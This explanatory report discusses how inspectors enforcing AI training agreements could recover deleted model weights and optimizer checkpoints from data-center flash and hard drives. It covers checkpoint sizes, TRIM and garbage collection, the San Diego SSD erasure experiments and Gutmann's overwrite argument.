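# Recovering deleted AI model weights and checkpoints from storage media

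## What a checkpoint is, where it is kept and what deleting it does

Data recovery is the reading of information from a storage device after the computer has stopped listing it. Police laboratories do it with seized phones and laptops, and repair firms do it for people who have deleted files by mistake. It could also matter for controlling artificial intelligence. Researchers have proposed agreements that would limit the training of large AI models. Such a limit needs an outside inspector to check whether the operator, the company or state that runs a data center, has kept to the agreement.

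An inspector may arrive after the training run has ended and the operator has deleted its files. The inspector can then examine only the flash drives and hard drives, often thousands of them, and the servers that connect them. Some of the model may still be there, and how much depends on which devices stored a copy and what the delete command did to each one.

### What a training run saves

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights over many rounds, called iterations. In each iteration, the software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, anyone with the weights and a modest amount of code that describes how to combine them can run the model.

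The optimizer is the rule that turns the measured error into a change to each weight. Most large training runs use Adam or a variant of it. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the recent corrections and another of their squares, called the first and second moments. A finished model does not need the moments, but a run that lost them could not pick up where it stopped. A checkpoint, the copy a run saves of itself during training, therefore usually holds the optimizer's state as well as the weights, plus bookkeeping such as settings and random seeds.

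Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026), in *DataStates-LLM*, found that a checkpoint of Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights held 82 GB of optimizer state, 13 GB of weights and about 40 MB of other data.

Training runs save checkpoints often because hardware failures are common on large machines. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B took 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic). *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the run was interrupted 466 times, and that 419 of the interruptions were unexpected failures of GPUs or of the computers that house them. Maurya and colleagues give a rate of one failure every 2.8 hours, which matches the 466 interruptions and so must include the planned stops. A run that stops without a recent checkpoint loses all the work done since its last one.

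The Young–Daly formula is the usual way to decide how often to save a checkpoint. If each save delays training by C minutes and failures occur every M minutes on average, the best interval between saves is about √(2 × C × M) minutes. With a one-minute delay per save and a failure every 2.8 hours (168 minutes), that is roughly 18 minutes.

A public example is close to this. Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights, was trained in 2025 on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, used the same formula and saved a checkpoint every 250 iterations. At the speed and batch size in their scaling tests on 4,096 GPUs, 250 iterations would take about 24 minutes. The production run lasted roughly three months, so at that pace it would have written more than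 5,000 checkpoints.

Failures are only one reason to save checkpoints. Maurya and colleagues also mention loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error. These hit Google's PaLM and the Chinese model GLM-130B, and the practical cure is to go back to an earlier checkpoint and change something. Researchers save intermediate copies to study how a model develops, and computing centers save them so that a more urgent job can interrupt a running one. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most demanding of these uses require a checkpoint at every iteration.

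All this favors the inspector. A run produces a long series of near-copies, not a single file that the operator can delete once. Operators delete most of these copies during the run, because few would pay to keep them all.

### How large the files are

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, gives an idea of how large a model that an operator has kept secret might be today. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, which here means the same as weights. According to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the weights have been free to download since 29 October 2026, so nobody needs to recover them.

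Computers commonly store a model's weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. At that size, Mistral Large 4's 1.05 trillion weights take up 2.1 TB.

Training needs more than the 16-bit weights. Adam's corrections are often so small that a 16-bit number would round them away, so the optimizer works on a second, more precise copy of the weights. Han and colleagues count 12 bytes per parameter in standard practice, 4 each for this 32-bit master copy, the first moment and the second moment, on top of the 2 bytes for the 16-bit weights. For Mistral Large 4, the 12 bytes come to 12.6 TB and all 14 to 14.7 TB. The lower figure better estimates the minimum a run must keep, because software can recreate the 16-bit copy by rounding the master copy.

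The formula predicts that optimizer state should be six times the size of the 16-bit weights. Maurya and colleagues measured ratios of 6.0, 6.3 and 5.9 for Llama 2 models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. The ratio would differ for a run with a different optimizer or with moments at lower precision.

Companies shrink a model before deploying it by storing each weight in fewer bits, which reduces its quality somewhat. The sizes of the reduced versions below come from Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), a Polish report on the release. The other figures are calculated.

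| Form of a model with 1.05 trillion weights | Size |
|---|---|
| Smallest community version, about 2 bits per weight | 298 GB |
| Mistral's version in NVFP4, a 4-bit format | about 610 GB |
| Mistral's official version in FP8, an 8-bit format | just over 1 TB |
| 16-bit weights | 2.1 TB |
| 32-bit weights and two Adam moments | 12.6 TB |
| The same with the 16-bit weights added | 14.7 TB |

The smallest usable copy is thus about a fiftieth the size of the largest. An inspector who counts only full checkpoints will look for a shelf of drives and may miss a copy on a single drive in a desk drawer.

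### Where the copies lie

A checkpoint starts as the weights and moments held in GPU memory during training. A large model is split across GPUs, and each GPU writes out its own portion, called a shard, separately. Gossman and colleagues describe the route from GPU memory to the host computer's main memory, then to that computer's local drive, and then over the network to shared storage.

The two kinds of memory lose their contents when the power goes off, so they matter to an inspector only if the machines are still running. Some designs rely heavily on them anyway. In TierCheck, built by Han and colleagues, each computer keeps recent checkpoint data in its own memory and copies it to a neighbor in the same rack. The system sends complete snapshots, called base checkpoints, to remote storage less often. Between base checkpoints it saves only compressed changes, which stay in memory. It clears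 the old copies from memory once the matching base checkpoint has safely reached remote storage. After a power cut, the newest state on any drive would therefore be the last base checkpoint, some way behind the point training had reached. Han and colleagues tested a prototype on 16 GPUs, with models of up to 40 billion weights, so it may show where the engineering is going but isn't evidence of what the largest operators run today.

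Local drives are easier to overlook. If a run saves checkpoint shards to them before copying the shards to shared storage, each of several thousand computers has had shards on its own flash drive. Deleting the checkpoint from shared storage does not remove those shards, so an operator who wants them gone has to clean each machine.

Most of the evidence will be on the shared storage. In large clusters this is usually a parallel file system such as Lustre, software that spreads files over many storage servers so that thousands of machines can read and write at once. Metadata servers keep the names and locations of files, and object storage servers keep the contents. A checkpoint is stored there in many pieces. Gossman and colleagues describe hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint with DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. TorchSnapshot, another saving tool, splits large objects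 into 512 MB chunks, so 2.1 TB of weights would make about 4,000 chunks and a full training checkpoint about 24,000.

A parallel file system may store data on flash drives, hard drives or both, and the choice affects what survives. Alps has 5 PB of flash storage and 100 PB of hard-drive storage (a petabyte is 1,000 TB). Coles and colleagues at first found that training speed was uneven, and traced this largely to competition for the shared storage. They moved the training data to flash, because reading it involves many small requests that need quick responses, and sent checkpoints to the hard drives. The hard drives had much more space and were fast enough for checkpoints, which are saved in a few very large continuous writes. The run could also keep computing while the writes finished.

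*ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes a checkpointing system for large models that writes new checkpoints to servers with flash drives. Once a file has gone unmodified for longer than a set limit, the system moves its contents to servers with hard drives and points the old file name at the new location, so the user sees no change. Because the move is meant to free the flash, the system will treat the space the first copy occupied as empty. An inspector who follows the file names to the hard drives would miss whatever is left on the flash.

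Copies are also kept off-site. Han and colleagues list Amazon S3, a commercial object storage service, alongside Lustre among the usual destinations for checkpoints. Object storage may be in another company's data center, perhaps in another country, where the inspector may have no right of access. Backups raise the same problem, since a sensible operator keeps them away from the originals.

Inference servers, the machines that run the finished model, need only the weights. Every example on the model card for Mistral Large 4 uses eight GPUs, according to News.at. The software on such a server typically loads the weights from a drive at startup. An operator that serves a popular model may have hundreds of these servers, each with a complete copy. Staff at Hugging Face, the site that hosts the download, also ran Mistral Large 4 on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory, at about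 15 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second, according to Spider's Web.

### What an ordinary delete does

A drive stores data in numbered blocks, and a file system keeps an index that records each file's name, size, dates and the list of blocks that hold its contents. When a user deletes a file, the file system removes the index entry and marks those blocks as free. It leaves the old contents in place until it reuses the blocks, because wiping 12.6 TB would take a long time and an ordinary user gains nothing from it.

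A remnant is data still physically on a device after the system has stopped listing it. Recovery software can often read remnants on a hard drive without special equipment. Flash drives are less predictable because the computer may send the drive a list of freed blocks, which the drive may then erase on its own schedule. On either kind of drive, a remnant helps an inspector only if the data is unencrypted or the key still exists.

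Deleting a file on a parallel file system removes both its name and its layout, which is the metadata server's record of which storage servers hold which parts of the file. The storage servers then free those parts. The contents may survive on hundreds of drives, but an inspector can no longer use the live index to find which file each part belongs to or what order the parts go in.

Many storage systems take snapshots, which preserve files as they were at a particular time, so a file deleted at noon can still be read from that morning's snapshot. Amazon S3 can also keep old versions of files. If a customer has turned this on, a simple delete request only hides the current version behind a marker. An inspector would do well to check for snapshots and old versions before sending any drive to a laboratory.

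How long remnants last depends on how fast new data arrives and how much free space there is to absorb it. Apertus saved a checkpoint of a terabyte or a little more every 24 minutes. At that rate, the checkpoints alone would add up to the capacity of the flash system on Alps in roughly two to three months, and to that of the hard-drive system in about four years. Actual times could differ because other scientists write to the same drives, and a file system may well reuse the space it has just freed before it turns to untouched areas. But on a large hard-drive system with plenty of room, deleted checkpoints could plausibly survive for months after a run, since the run is no longer writing new data over them.

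An operator who expects an inspection will not leave this to chance. The general word for deliberate removal is sanitization, any process meant to make data on a device infeasible to recover for a given level of effort. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes three methods:

- To clear a device is to overwrite or reset its storage through its normal commands, so that ordinary reading and recovery software find nothing.
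- To purge it is to remove the data so thoroughly that even a well-equipped laboratory could not get it back, while the device may remain usable.
- To destroy it is to put the data beyond such a laboratory and leave the device unable to store anything again.

An ordinary delete does not amount even to clearing.

### Detecting, identifying and rebuilding a model

How much of a model an inspector needs to recover depends on the agreement. The least demanding goal is detection, which means showing that a large model was stored on the devices. The recovered contents do not have to be complete, or even recognizable as a model. Surviving index entries that list thousands of files, with a new set every half hour for three months, would be strong evidence even if no weights were recovered.

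Anyone may download Mistral Large 4, so a terabyte of weights on a server proves only that somebody had a large model, perhaps lawfully. Optimizer state is stronger evidence of training, because the published versions are too small to contain any and an inference server doesn't need it. If an inspector finds weights together with optimizer moments several times their size, somebody was very probably training on that system, or had at least obtained a training checkpoint from somewhere else. It could still be a permitted run, such as further training of a published model.

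Identifying a deleted model means showing which model it was, and that requires a copy to compare against, either public or declared by the operator. With such a copy, a modest number of intact fragments might be enough, and their order would hardly matter. If the model was secret and no other copy exists, an inspector could perhaps establish its size and design but not which model it was.

Rebuilding the model means restoring it to working order, for instance to test what it can do. This is far harder. The inspector needs nearly all the weights, in the right places, but not the moments, which only matter for further training. If some weights are missing, the inspector may be able to recover them from the master copy in the optimizer state, which holds the same weights at higher precision. A reduced version from an inference server would also be enough.

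Full recovery can still be unlikely even when each chunk has a high chance of surviving. If each of the 4,000 or so chunks of the 16-bit weights had a 99.9% chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that all of them survived would be under 2%. This is only an illustration, because real losses are clustered, and one reused drive can take out many chunks and leave the rest alone. The long series of near-copies might help if an inspector could fill a hole in one checkpoint with the same stretch of the checkpoint from half an hour earlier. That seems likely to work tolerably well late in a run, when the weights change slowly, but this is a guess.

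The seriousness of a hole also depends on which part of the model is missing. Mistral Large 4 consists largely of 128 sub-networks, called experts, and News.at reports that only four of them, plus one shared expert, take part in any one step of computation. If the missing chunks all belonged to one rarely used expert, the model might run almost normally, but a hole in the shared expert would affect every answer.

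## Flash drives: the San Diego recovery experiments

When a computer overwrites part of a file on a hard drive, the drive normally writes the new data over the old. Flash memory cannot be overwritten in place, so a flash drive writes the new data elsewhere and leaves the old data, sometimes for a long time, in places that the computer cannot address.

### Why a flash drive keeps old copies

Flash memory stores data as electric charge trapped in microscopic cells. In the simplest chips, each cell holds one bit, which reads as 0 if the cell is charged and 1 if it is not. Denser chips distinguish several levels of charge, so each cell can hold two or more bits.

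The cells form pages, and the pages form blocks. Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011), in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, examined chips with pages of 2 to 8 KB and 64 to 256 pages in a block. (A flash block is much larger than the numbered block that a file system uses, which is more clearly called an "address".) A chip can write one page at a time, but writing can only turn 1s into 0s. Turning 0s back into 1s requires erasing a whole block.

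Each erase also wears the cells a little. A group at the University of California, San Diego, studied chips with datasheet limits of 100,000 write and erase cycles for chips with one bit per cell, and 5,000 or 10,000 for chips with two.

The flash translation layer hides all this from the computer. It is software that runs on the drive's own processor, the controller, and it keeps a map from addresses to physical pages. Suppose part of a checkpoint is stored at address 700, and the computer overwrites the file:

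1. The computer sends new contents for address 700.
2. The old contents are in a block that also holds other data, so the drive cannot erase that page alone. The translation layer writes the new contents to an empty page in another block.
3. It changes the map so that address 700 leads to the new page, and marks the old page as invalid.
4. A computer that reads address 700 now gets the new contents. The old page keeps its charge until the drive erases the whole block around it.

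The drive eventually runs short of empty blocks, and garbage collection frees more. The translation layer picks a block with many invalid pages, copies the pages still in use to another block, and erases the first one. Wear leveling affects which blocks it fills next, because writing repeatedly to the same few would wear them out early. King and Vidas (2011) warn in *Empirical Analysis of Solid State Disk Data Retention* that a drive may move data while the operating system reports no change.

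Both processes need spare space, so manufacturers build in more flash than they advertise. This overprovisioning ranged from 6% to 25% in the San Diego drives. On a drive sold as 1 TB, that would be 60 to 250 GB that the computer cannot address, so ordinary programs cannot deliberately overwrite it.

Wei and colleagues created 1,000 small files on a drive, took the drive apart and found up to 16 old copies of some of them. A drive could prevent this buildup by erasing each old version immediately, but it would first have to copy everything else out of the block that held it. In the group's simulations, that made writes about 130 times slower on average.

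### What the San Diego group found in the chips

Wei and colleagues tested whether the usual ways of erasing a hard drive work on flash. They wrote an 88-byte pattern, which they called a fingerprint, to each test drive, with five copies in every 512-byte sector. Each fingerprint contained a sequence number, a checksum, and an identifier for the file or round of writing it belonged to. The group then ran an erasure method, dismantled the drive and read the flash chips directly through their pins, which bypassed the translation layer. The reading device cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200.

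Any fingerprint still on the chips was data the method had missed. An inspector looking for model weights would have a harder job, because weights carry no sequence numbers. The drives also spread data over their chips in different ways, and some put odd bytes on one chip and even bytes on another. However, in the translation layer that the group simulated, the drive writes each page's address beside its data so that it can rebuild the map when it starts up. Where a drive does this, an inspector could use the addresses to put fragments back in order.

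To test single files, the group filled drives with 1 GB files, applied a different method to each file, and repeated the experiment three times in different orders. SATA, in the table below, was the standard connection for drives inside PCs of that period. The ranges cover several runs of the same method.

| Method applied to one file | Left on SATA flash drives | Left on USB drives |
|---|---|---|
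| Ordinary delete | 4.3–91.3% | 99.4% |
| Gutmann's method, 35 overwrites | 0.8–4.3% | 71.7% |
| US Department of Defense, seven overwrites | 0.01–4.1% | 0–8.9% |
| US Air Force standard | 5.8–7.3% | 0–63.5% |
| British government standard, baseline version | 6.3–58.3% | 0.6% |
| Pseudorandom data | 6.2–75.7% | 1.1% |
| Mac OS X "Secure Erase Trash" | 67.0% | 9.8% |

Every method failed to erase the whole file. The overwriting methods left between about 4% and 75% of it in their worst runs on a SATA drive. These figures are lower bounds, because the methods were tested on the same drive and a later one could overwrite what an earlier one had left.

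Recovering 4% of a file would alarm someone trying to destroy it, but is of mixed value to an inspector. In a 1 GB file of 16-bit weights, 4% is 20 million weights, which is probably enough to compare with a model the operator has declared but far too few to rebuild one. Even the 91% that survived the mildest case of ordinary deletion would leave 9% of the weights missing.

The group also tested the advice to overwrite all of a drive's free space after deleting files. They filled a drive with small files of 4 KB and larger ones of at least 512 KB, deleted the small ones, and overwrote the free space 100 times. On a SATA drive, 87% of the deleted data survived with 20 MB free and 79% with 19.8 GB free. On a USB drive the figures were 64% and 53%, and defragmenting the files made almost no difference.

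The large volume of writes destroyed little of the deleted data, probably because the deleted files were scattered among files that remained. Each flash block would then have held a few invalid pages and many live ones, so cleaning it would have freed little space.

A deleted checkpoint is close to the opposite case, so the free-space result is a poor guide to how long checkpoints last. The 12.6 TB of training state for a model the size of Mistral Large 4, spread over 4,096 GPUs, would come to about 3 GB per GPU. Writing and then deleting a shard that large in one go fills whole blocks with invalid pages, and a drive can erase those blocks with the least work.

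Overwriting the entire drive worked much better. The group could test this on eight drives, and with data written in address order, seven were clean after one or two passes. A first pass can leave old data in the spare capacity, and a second usually forces the drive to reuse that as well. The eighth drive still held about 1 GB, or 1% of the data, after 20 passes. When the group filled one of the seven clean drives in random order and then ran a commercial four-pass program, a single fingerprint survived. The group ran random-order tests on few drives because one such pass would have taken 58 to 140 hours on four of the drives.

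Most drives also have a built-in command that, if the manufacturer implemented it correctly, erases everything, including areas the computer cannot address. Eight of the 12 drives listed support for it. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the group could not check the result. Of the other seven, four erased reliably. Two had a fault that made the command work only if the firmware, the drive's internal software, had recently been reset. Otherwise it erased a single address and returned an error. The seventh drive returned a success code but erased nothing, and the group could still open its file system.

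The figure of four is uncertain. Wei and colleagues also list three of those drives among the ones that encrypt, and they do not explain how they checked whether the erase had worked. They may have seen that the chips were blank, which would confirm that it had. But if they only searched for fingerprints, they would have found none in encrypted data even if the erase had failed.

The failures may matter more in a data center than in the laboratory. An operator wiping a cluster is likely to send the same command to thousands of drives of the same model and firmware. A fault like the seventh drive's would then leave the data on all of them.

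### TRIM, and why an empty address may not be empty

King and Vidas point out that the San Diego study did not cover TRIM, which was new at the time. Without TRIM, a drive cannot distinguish a deleted file from one still in use, so garbage collection keeps copying the deleted data from block to block. This preserves evidence but wastes time and adds wear to the drive.

TRIM is a message from the operating system that lists addresses whose contents it no longer needs. The drive can then treat the pages at those addresses as invalid and not copy them when it cleans a block. In NVMe, the connection that most data-center flash drives now use, the same function is named Deallocate.

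TRIM does not itself erase anything. According to Rossmann Group, a repair company, when a computer reads an address after TRIM, the controller looks the address up in its map, finds the contents marked invalid, and returns a block of zeros generated in its own memory. It never reads the flash, where the old charge stays until garbage collection reaches it.

The standard for eMMC, a type of flash chip with a built-in controller that is common in phones and USB drives, allows the same gap. Schneider, Lautner and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Search of Lost Data* that after an erase or TRIM command, the addresses must read as all zeros or all ones, but the controller may postpone the physical erasure until a convenient time. After a Discard command, reads may still return the old data. The Sanitize command makes the chip remove all data that no address points to.

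Most experiments on TRIM have measured only what the computer can read. King and Vidas tested 15 flash drives from ten manufacturers, with a hard drive for comparison. Six of the flash drives supported TRIM, and only one of the three operating systems used, Windows 7, sent the command. King and Vidas copied a 650 MB file and a 900 KB text file to each drive, deleted them and tried to read the contents back.

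- With TRIM, they recovered none of the large file from any of the six drives. Three drives with Intel's controller also returned nothing of the small file, while the other three returned about a quarter of it.
- Without TRIM, on the same six drives under Windows XP, they recovered practically all of both files after deletion.

The researchers read data through the drive's normal interface, so a result of 0% means the drive returned nothing useful, though the chips may still have held data.

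ACE Lab's *PC-3000 SSD. Beyond TRIM* demonstrates the difference. A user had deleted files from an Apacer SATA drive, and the file system still listed their names and locations, but the addresses read as zeros. The company, which sells data recovery equipment, loaded substitute firmware into the drive's controller and searched for older versions of the translation map. The drive saves its map to flash, where old versions can remain like any other old data. With these older maps in place, the deleted files contained data again, though ACE Lab warns that parts of some files may already be gone.

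This is promising for an inspector, but the evidence is weak. ACE Lab profits if people believe the method works, and the demonstration covers only one drive. ACE Lab does not report for it what share of the data was recovered or how much time had passed since the deletion. The company states that the procedure is the same for NVMe drives but does not demonstrate it on one.

### How quickly the data goes

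An inspector can recover trimmed data only until garbage collection erases it, and experiments disagree about how long that takes. In an early experiment, reported in *Solid State Drives*, Bell and Boddington (2010) quick-formatted a flash drive, replacing only the file system's index, and then cut the power. When they restored power, garbage collection started on its own and made the data unrecoverable within minutes. A write blocker, which forensic examiners put between the computer and the drive to stop write commands, did not prevent this.

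King and Vidas considered this result of limited use because it came from a single drive and small files of 10 KB. However, the drive ran under Windows XP, which doesn't send TRIM commands, so its firmware must have identified the deleted data some other way, perhaps by inspecting the file system's records. Some drives may therefore erase deleted data even without TRIM.

*SSD Forensic* (Hadi, Khan and Harris, 2023) describes a comparison by Alastair Nisbet and colleagues of the standard file systems of Windows, Mac OS and Linux. With TRIM on, deleted data was almost unrecoverable under all three. The Linux file system, ext4, sent its TRIM messages in batches, so recovery was possible for a short time after a deletion. This matters more to an inspector than the Windows results, since AI clusters run almost entirely on Linux. Many Linux systems send TRIM only in a scheduled run, commonly once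 a week, so a file deleted the day before an inspection may still be readable with ordinary software.

TRIM commands may never reach some drives. Hadi and colleagues write that TRIM does not work for drives in a RAID, which combines several drives into one, or for storage attached over a network. That is probably too sweeping for current equipment, but servers use this kind of setup. An inspector should find out whether each layer between the file system and the drives passes TRIM along.

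In their own tests on three 64 GB SATA drives, the survival of deleted data depended on the manufacturer, the time elapsed, and the type and size of the files. Varghese, in *A Study on the Impact of TRIM and Garbage Collection*, tested five drives with three combinations of operating system and file system. Data loss over time followed a predictable pattern, and larger files were more likely to be lost permanently. King and Vidas likewise recovered part of a small file and none of a large one, and checkpoint files are larger than any file in these tests.

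*Solid state drives and the forensic process*, a Purdue University thesis, found that 0% of the data was recoverable after TRIM, but the names and properties of the files were still intact. An inspector who only needs to detect a training run could use that information.

Garbage collection can erase deleted data only while the drive has power. Coastal Carolina University's *SSD Forensics* explains that firmware can run whenever the drive is powered, so a write blocker does not prevent all changes. An inspector who wants to recover the remnants should therefore disconnect the flash drives from power early and not switch them on again without a way to stop garbage collection. Pulling the drives out is better than shutting the machines down, which would also wipe whatever the GPUs and main memory hold. Wei and colleagues cite a manufacturers' guarantee that new flash chips will keep their charge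 without power for at least ten years, though this period shrinks as a chip wears.

*Security of IoT Device* (2022) argues that old data very likely survives TRIM in at least one block, because a manufacturer who guarantees only 1,000 erase cycles will make the erasures that follow TRIM infrequent. The reasoning is plausible, but it is based on the manufacturer's incentives, not on measurements.

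Schneider and colleagues bought 614 cheap USB drives, sold as new, and found earlier users' data on 75 of them, probably because manufacturers had built in recycled memory chips without properly erasing them. An operator whose drives contain fragments of a large model could similarly tell an inspector that the drives came second-hand from another AI company. That would be hard to believe if every drive in the cluster held matching fragments, but harder to dismiss if only a few did.

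### Reading the chips of a modern drive

The San Diego group could read chips directly because most of their drives stored data in nearly the same form the computer sent it. Drives today process data more heavily before writing it, and anyone who removes the chips has to undo that processing.

Scrambling is the least serious obstacle. Long runs of identical bits can disturb neighboring cells, so before writing, the hardware combines the data with a fixed, random-looking pattern that evens out the 1s and 0s. *Descrambling the Scrambler* (2026) extracted these patterns, called scrambling keys, from chips with one and two bits per cell. The patterns were typically 16 to 64 bytes long and repeated for a while before changing to a new sequence. They varied from page to page but were the same in every block and in all chips with the same part number. An inspector could therefore work out the pattern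 on a spare chip and apply it to the seized ones. This would not be enough for a drive whose controller adds its own scrambling.

Error correction is more of a nuisance. Cells that hold three or four bits, now the usual kind in large drives, have closely spaced charge levels, and the chip regularly misreads some. The controller stores check bits with every page and uses them to repair the errors when it reads the page. Anyone who reads the chip directly gets the uncorrected data, and to repair it has to find out which code the manufacturer used and how the controller arranges the check bits. A few scattered errors would hardly prevent an inspector from recognizing a known model, but they could be serious for someone rebuilding one, since a flipped bit in the wrong position can turn a tiny weight into an enormous one.

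Encryption in the controller ends chip-level reading altogether unless the inspector has the key, which normally never leaves the drive.

Leaving the chips in place and reading them through the controller, as in ACE Lab's demonstration, avoids all of these problems. The controller's own circuits can then descramble, correct and decrypt the old pages just as they do live ones. This requires firmware that fits the controller. ACE Lab's method begins with choosing a tool that supports the particular chip, and data-center drives commonly accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. These requirements may stop a private laboratory, but an inspectorate backed by an international agreement might be able to require the manufacturer's help.

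### Traces in scrubbed cells

After the drive erases a block, at most a slight difference in charge remains. Wei and colleagues note that the voltage of an erased cell may depend on what the cell held before. King and Vidas cite 2005 work by Skorobogatov that found data may be extractable from flash cells even after deletion, but that extracting it is extremely difficult.

Scrubbing, a method that Wei and colleagues proposed for destroying single pages, has a related weakness in that it can damage other pages. It changes every remaining 1 in the page to 0, which is the only change flash permits without an erase. On chips with one bit per cell, this caused no errors elsewhere. On chips with two bits per cell, it always ruined one other page, which shared the same cells, and on several models it began to damage further pages in the block, sometimes after only a few scrubs.

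Hasan and Ray (2020) showed in *Data Recovery from "Scrubbed" NAND Flash Storage* that scrubbed data can be partly or completely recovered from a commercial chip. Their method relies on cells losing charge with age. A cell that held a 0 from the start has been leaking charge since the file was written, while a cell that the scrub changed from 1 to 0 has a fresh charge. Both normally read as 0, but the difference in charge reveals the earlier value, and the researchers could detect it through the chip's standard digital interface, without a microscope. To prevent this, they propose adding charge in smaller amounts according to the age of the file, so that old and new 0s look alike.

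This attack would help an inspector only in narrow circumstances. It works on pages that the drive scrubbed, so it does not apply to an ordinary drive that erases its blocks. The file must also have aged before the scrub, but most checkpoints exist for only hours or days. The experiments demonstrated the attack on a memory chip, whereas a checkpoint covers trillions of cells on many drives, and scrambling and error correction would make recovery harder.

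Engineers are meanwhile working on drives that would leave no remnants to begin with:

- Raquibuzzaman, Buddhanoy and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Data Sanitization on Multi-Level-Cell NAND Flash Memory*, destroyed single pages on commercial chips without harming valid data in the pages that share their cells.
- Buddhanoy, Milenkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Page-Overwrite Data Sanitization in 3D NAND Flash*, propose a similar method for chips that stack their cells in layers.
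- Kim, Orosa and colleagues (2020), in *Evanesco*, leave the data where it is and have the chip block access to it, which would defeat direct reading of the chip as well.

If manufacturers adopt any of these, a deleted checkpoint could become unreadable at the moment of deletion.

### From the drives of 2011 to those in an AI cluster

The mechanism behind the San Diego results is unchanged in today's drives. Flash erases only by the block, so every drive writes new versions of data elsewhere and keeps spare capacity that the computer cannot address. Kim and colleagues, writing about the stacked chips that modern drives use, still found it hard to remove one file permanently without a large loss of speed or reliability. Overwriting alone therefore does not reliably destroy checkpoint files on a flash drive.

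The percentages can't be generalized, because they come from tests that left out TRIM and covered only 12 drives, three of them USB sticks. For a checkpoint on a drive that receives TRIM, 91% is far too optimistic, and King and Vidas's results suggest that ordinary reading will recover almost nothing. Where TRIM never reaches the drive, the old figures for ordinary deletion may still be roughly right. The faults in the erase commands were specific to certain firmware versions and are weak evidence of how often such commands fail now.

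It is much less clear how much trimmed data a laboratory could get from a large NVMe drive through the controller, and for how long. The drives named in these experiments are small and connect over SATA or USB, and ACE Lab's claim about NVMe is an assertion. On data-center drives, trimmed data could be erased quickly or persist. These drives stay powered around the clock, so they have plenty of time for garbage collection, but one with ample free space has little need to do it quickly.

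Since a cluster typically contains thousands of identical drives, an inspector would need only a dozen spares of the same model to repeat the San Diego method. The inspector's laboratory could write a known pattern the size of a checkpoint shard, delete it under the operator's settings, and try to recover it after an hour, a day and a month. The manufacturer's cooperation would make this considerably easier.

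## Hard drives: what one overwrite leaves

A hard drive stores data on spinning disks, called platters, coated with a thin magnetic film. A head on a moving arm flies a few nanometers above the film and magnetizes tiny regions in one of two directions. The regions form circular tracks, and the drive divides each track into sectors, usually of 4,096 bytes. To read a sector, the head senses where the direction of magnetization flips, and the electronics turn the pattern of flips back into bits.

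The head of a conventional hard drive can remagnetize a region without erasing it first, so the drive doesn't need garbage collection or TRIM, and a deleted file's contents stay on the disk until new data overwrites them.

This is the easiest case for an inspector. The contents can be read through the drive's ordinary connection, and a write blocker is enough to protect them because the drive does not erase data on its own. The inspector can also switch the drive off and take it away, since the film stays magnetized for years without power. Without the file system's index, the inspector has to use carving, which means recovering files from the raw data alone. Carving works better on checkpoints than on most files because a training run saves them in very large continuous writes, as Apertus did on the hard drives of Alps, so they tend to lie in long unbroken stretches.

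The main constraint is time, since reading a whole 30 TB drive at 270 MB/s takes about 31 hours. A full copy also needs another 30 TB of space. Sampling is a much quicker way to detect checkpoint remnants. If they cover 1% of a drive, 1,000 reads at random places would miss all of them about once in 23,000 tries and take less than a minute. The inspector would still need a way to recognize weights in a small sample.

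### Gutmann's argument and the 35 passes

The long-running dispute over whether any data survives an overwrite began with Gutmann's *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory* (1996), which argued that the write head sets the direction of magnetization in most, but not all, of the film under it.

The overwritten bit slightly changes the strength of the new signal. In Gutmann's simplified account, a 1 written over a 0 reads as about 0.95, and a 1 written over another 1 as about 1.05. The drive treats both as 1. Someone who recorded the head's raw output with a good digital oscilloscope could calculate the ideal signal, subtract it from the recording, and infer the earlier bits from the remainder.

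The head also never returns to exactly the same path, so a thin strip of old data can survive at the edge of the track, beside the new data. The drive's own head averages over the whole width of the track and picks up the strip only as noise. A magnetic force microscope, which moves a sharp magnetic tip over the surface and measures the force on it, can image the strip directly. Gutmann estimated that a beginner could get a first picture in about five minutes, and that each further picture of a chosen spot would take two to ten minutes. He added that intelligence agencies had a lot of expertise in recovering such data, but gave no source.

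Gutmann's remedy was to flip the film's magnetization back and forth as often and as deeply as possible. Drives encode a file's bits before recording them, to keep the flips from coming too close together or too far apart. The best pattern for wiping a drive depends on its code, and Gutmann did not know which code a given drive would use. He therefore listed 27 patterns that covered all the common codes, with four passes of random data before them and four after, for a total of 35 passes.

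Many people took the 35 passes as a rule for every drive. Gutmann complained in a 2009 message to a cryptography mailing list that they treated the number as "a kind of voodoo incantation". Each drive uses only one code, so no drive ever needed all 35 passes. Drives made since the mid-1990s use a different reading method, PRML, which works out the most likely sequence of bits from overlapping signals. Gutmann recommended a few passes of random data for these drives. He thought it unlikely that anything could be recovered from a recent drive, "except perhaps a single level" of old data. An earlier version of the text, which Kleiman forwarded to a security mailing list in 2005, still allowed for one or two levels.

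Gutmann also argued that nobody could find the traces of a 10 KB secret among 80 GB of other traces. This is somewhat reassuring for short documents but not for models, because a 2.1 TB file is easy to find.

### Whether anyone has done it

Economist Daniel Feenberg looked up many of Gutmann's references while writing *Can Intelligence Agencies Read Overwritten Data?* for NBER. He found studies that had imaged individual bits, but none that had read back a file. He also searched the web for an hour and found no laboratory that claimed to read overwritten data, and an Australian homicide investigator wrote to him that the police had no such technology either.

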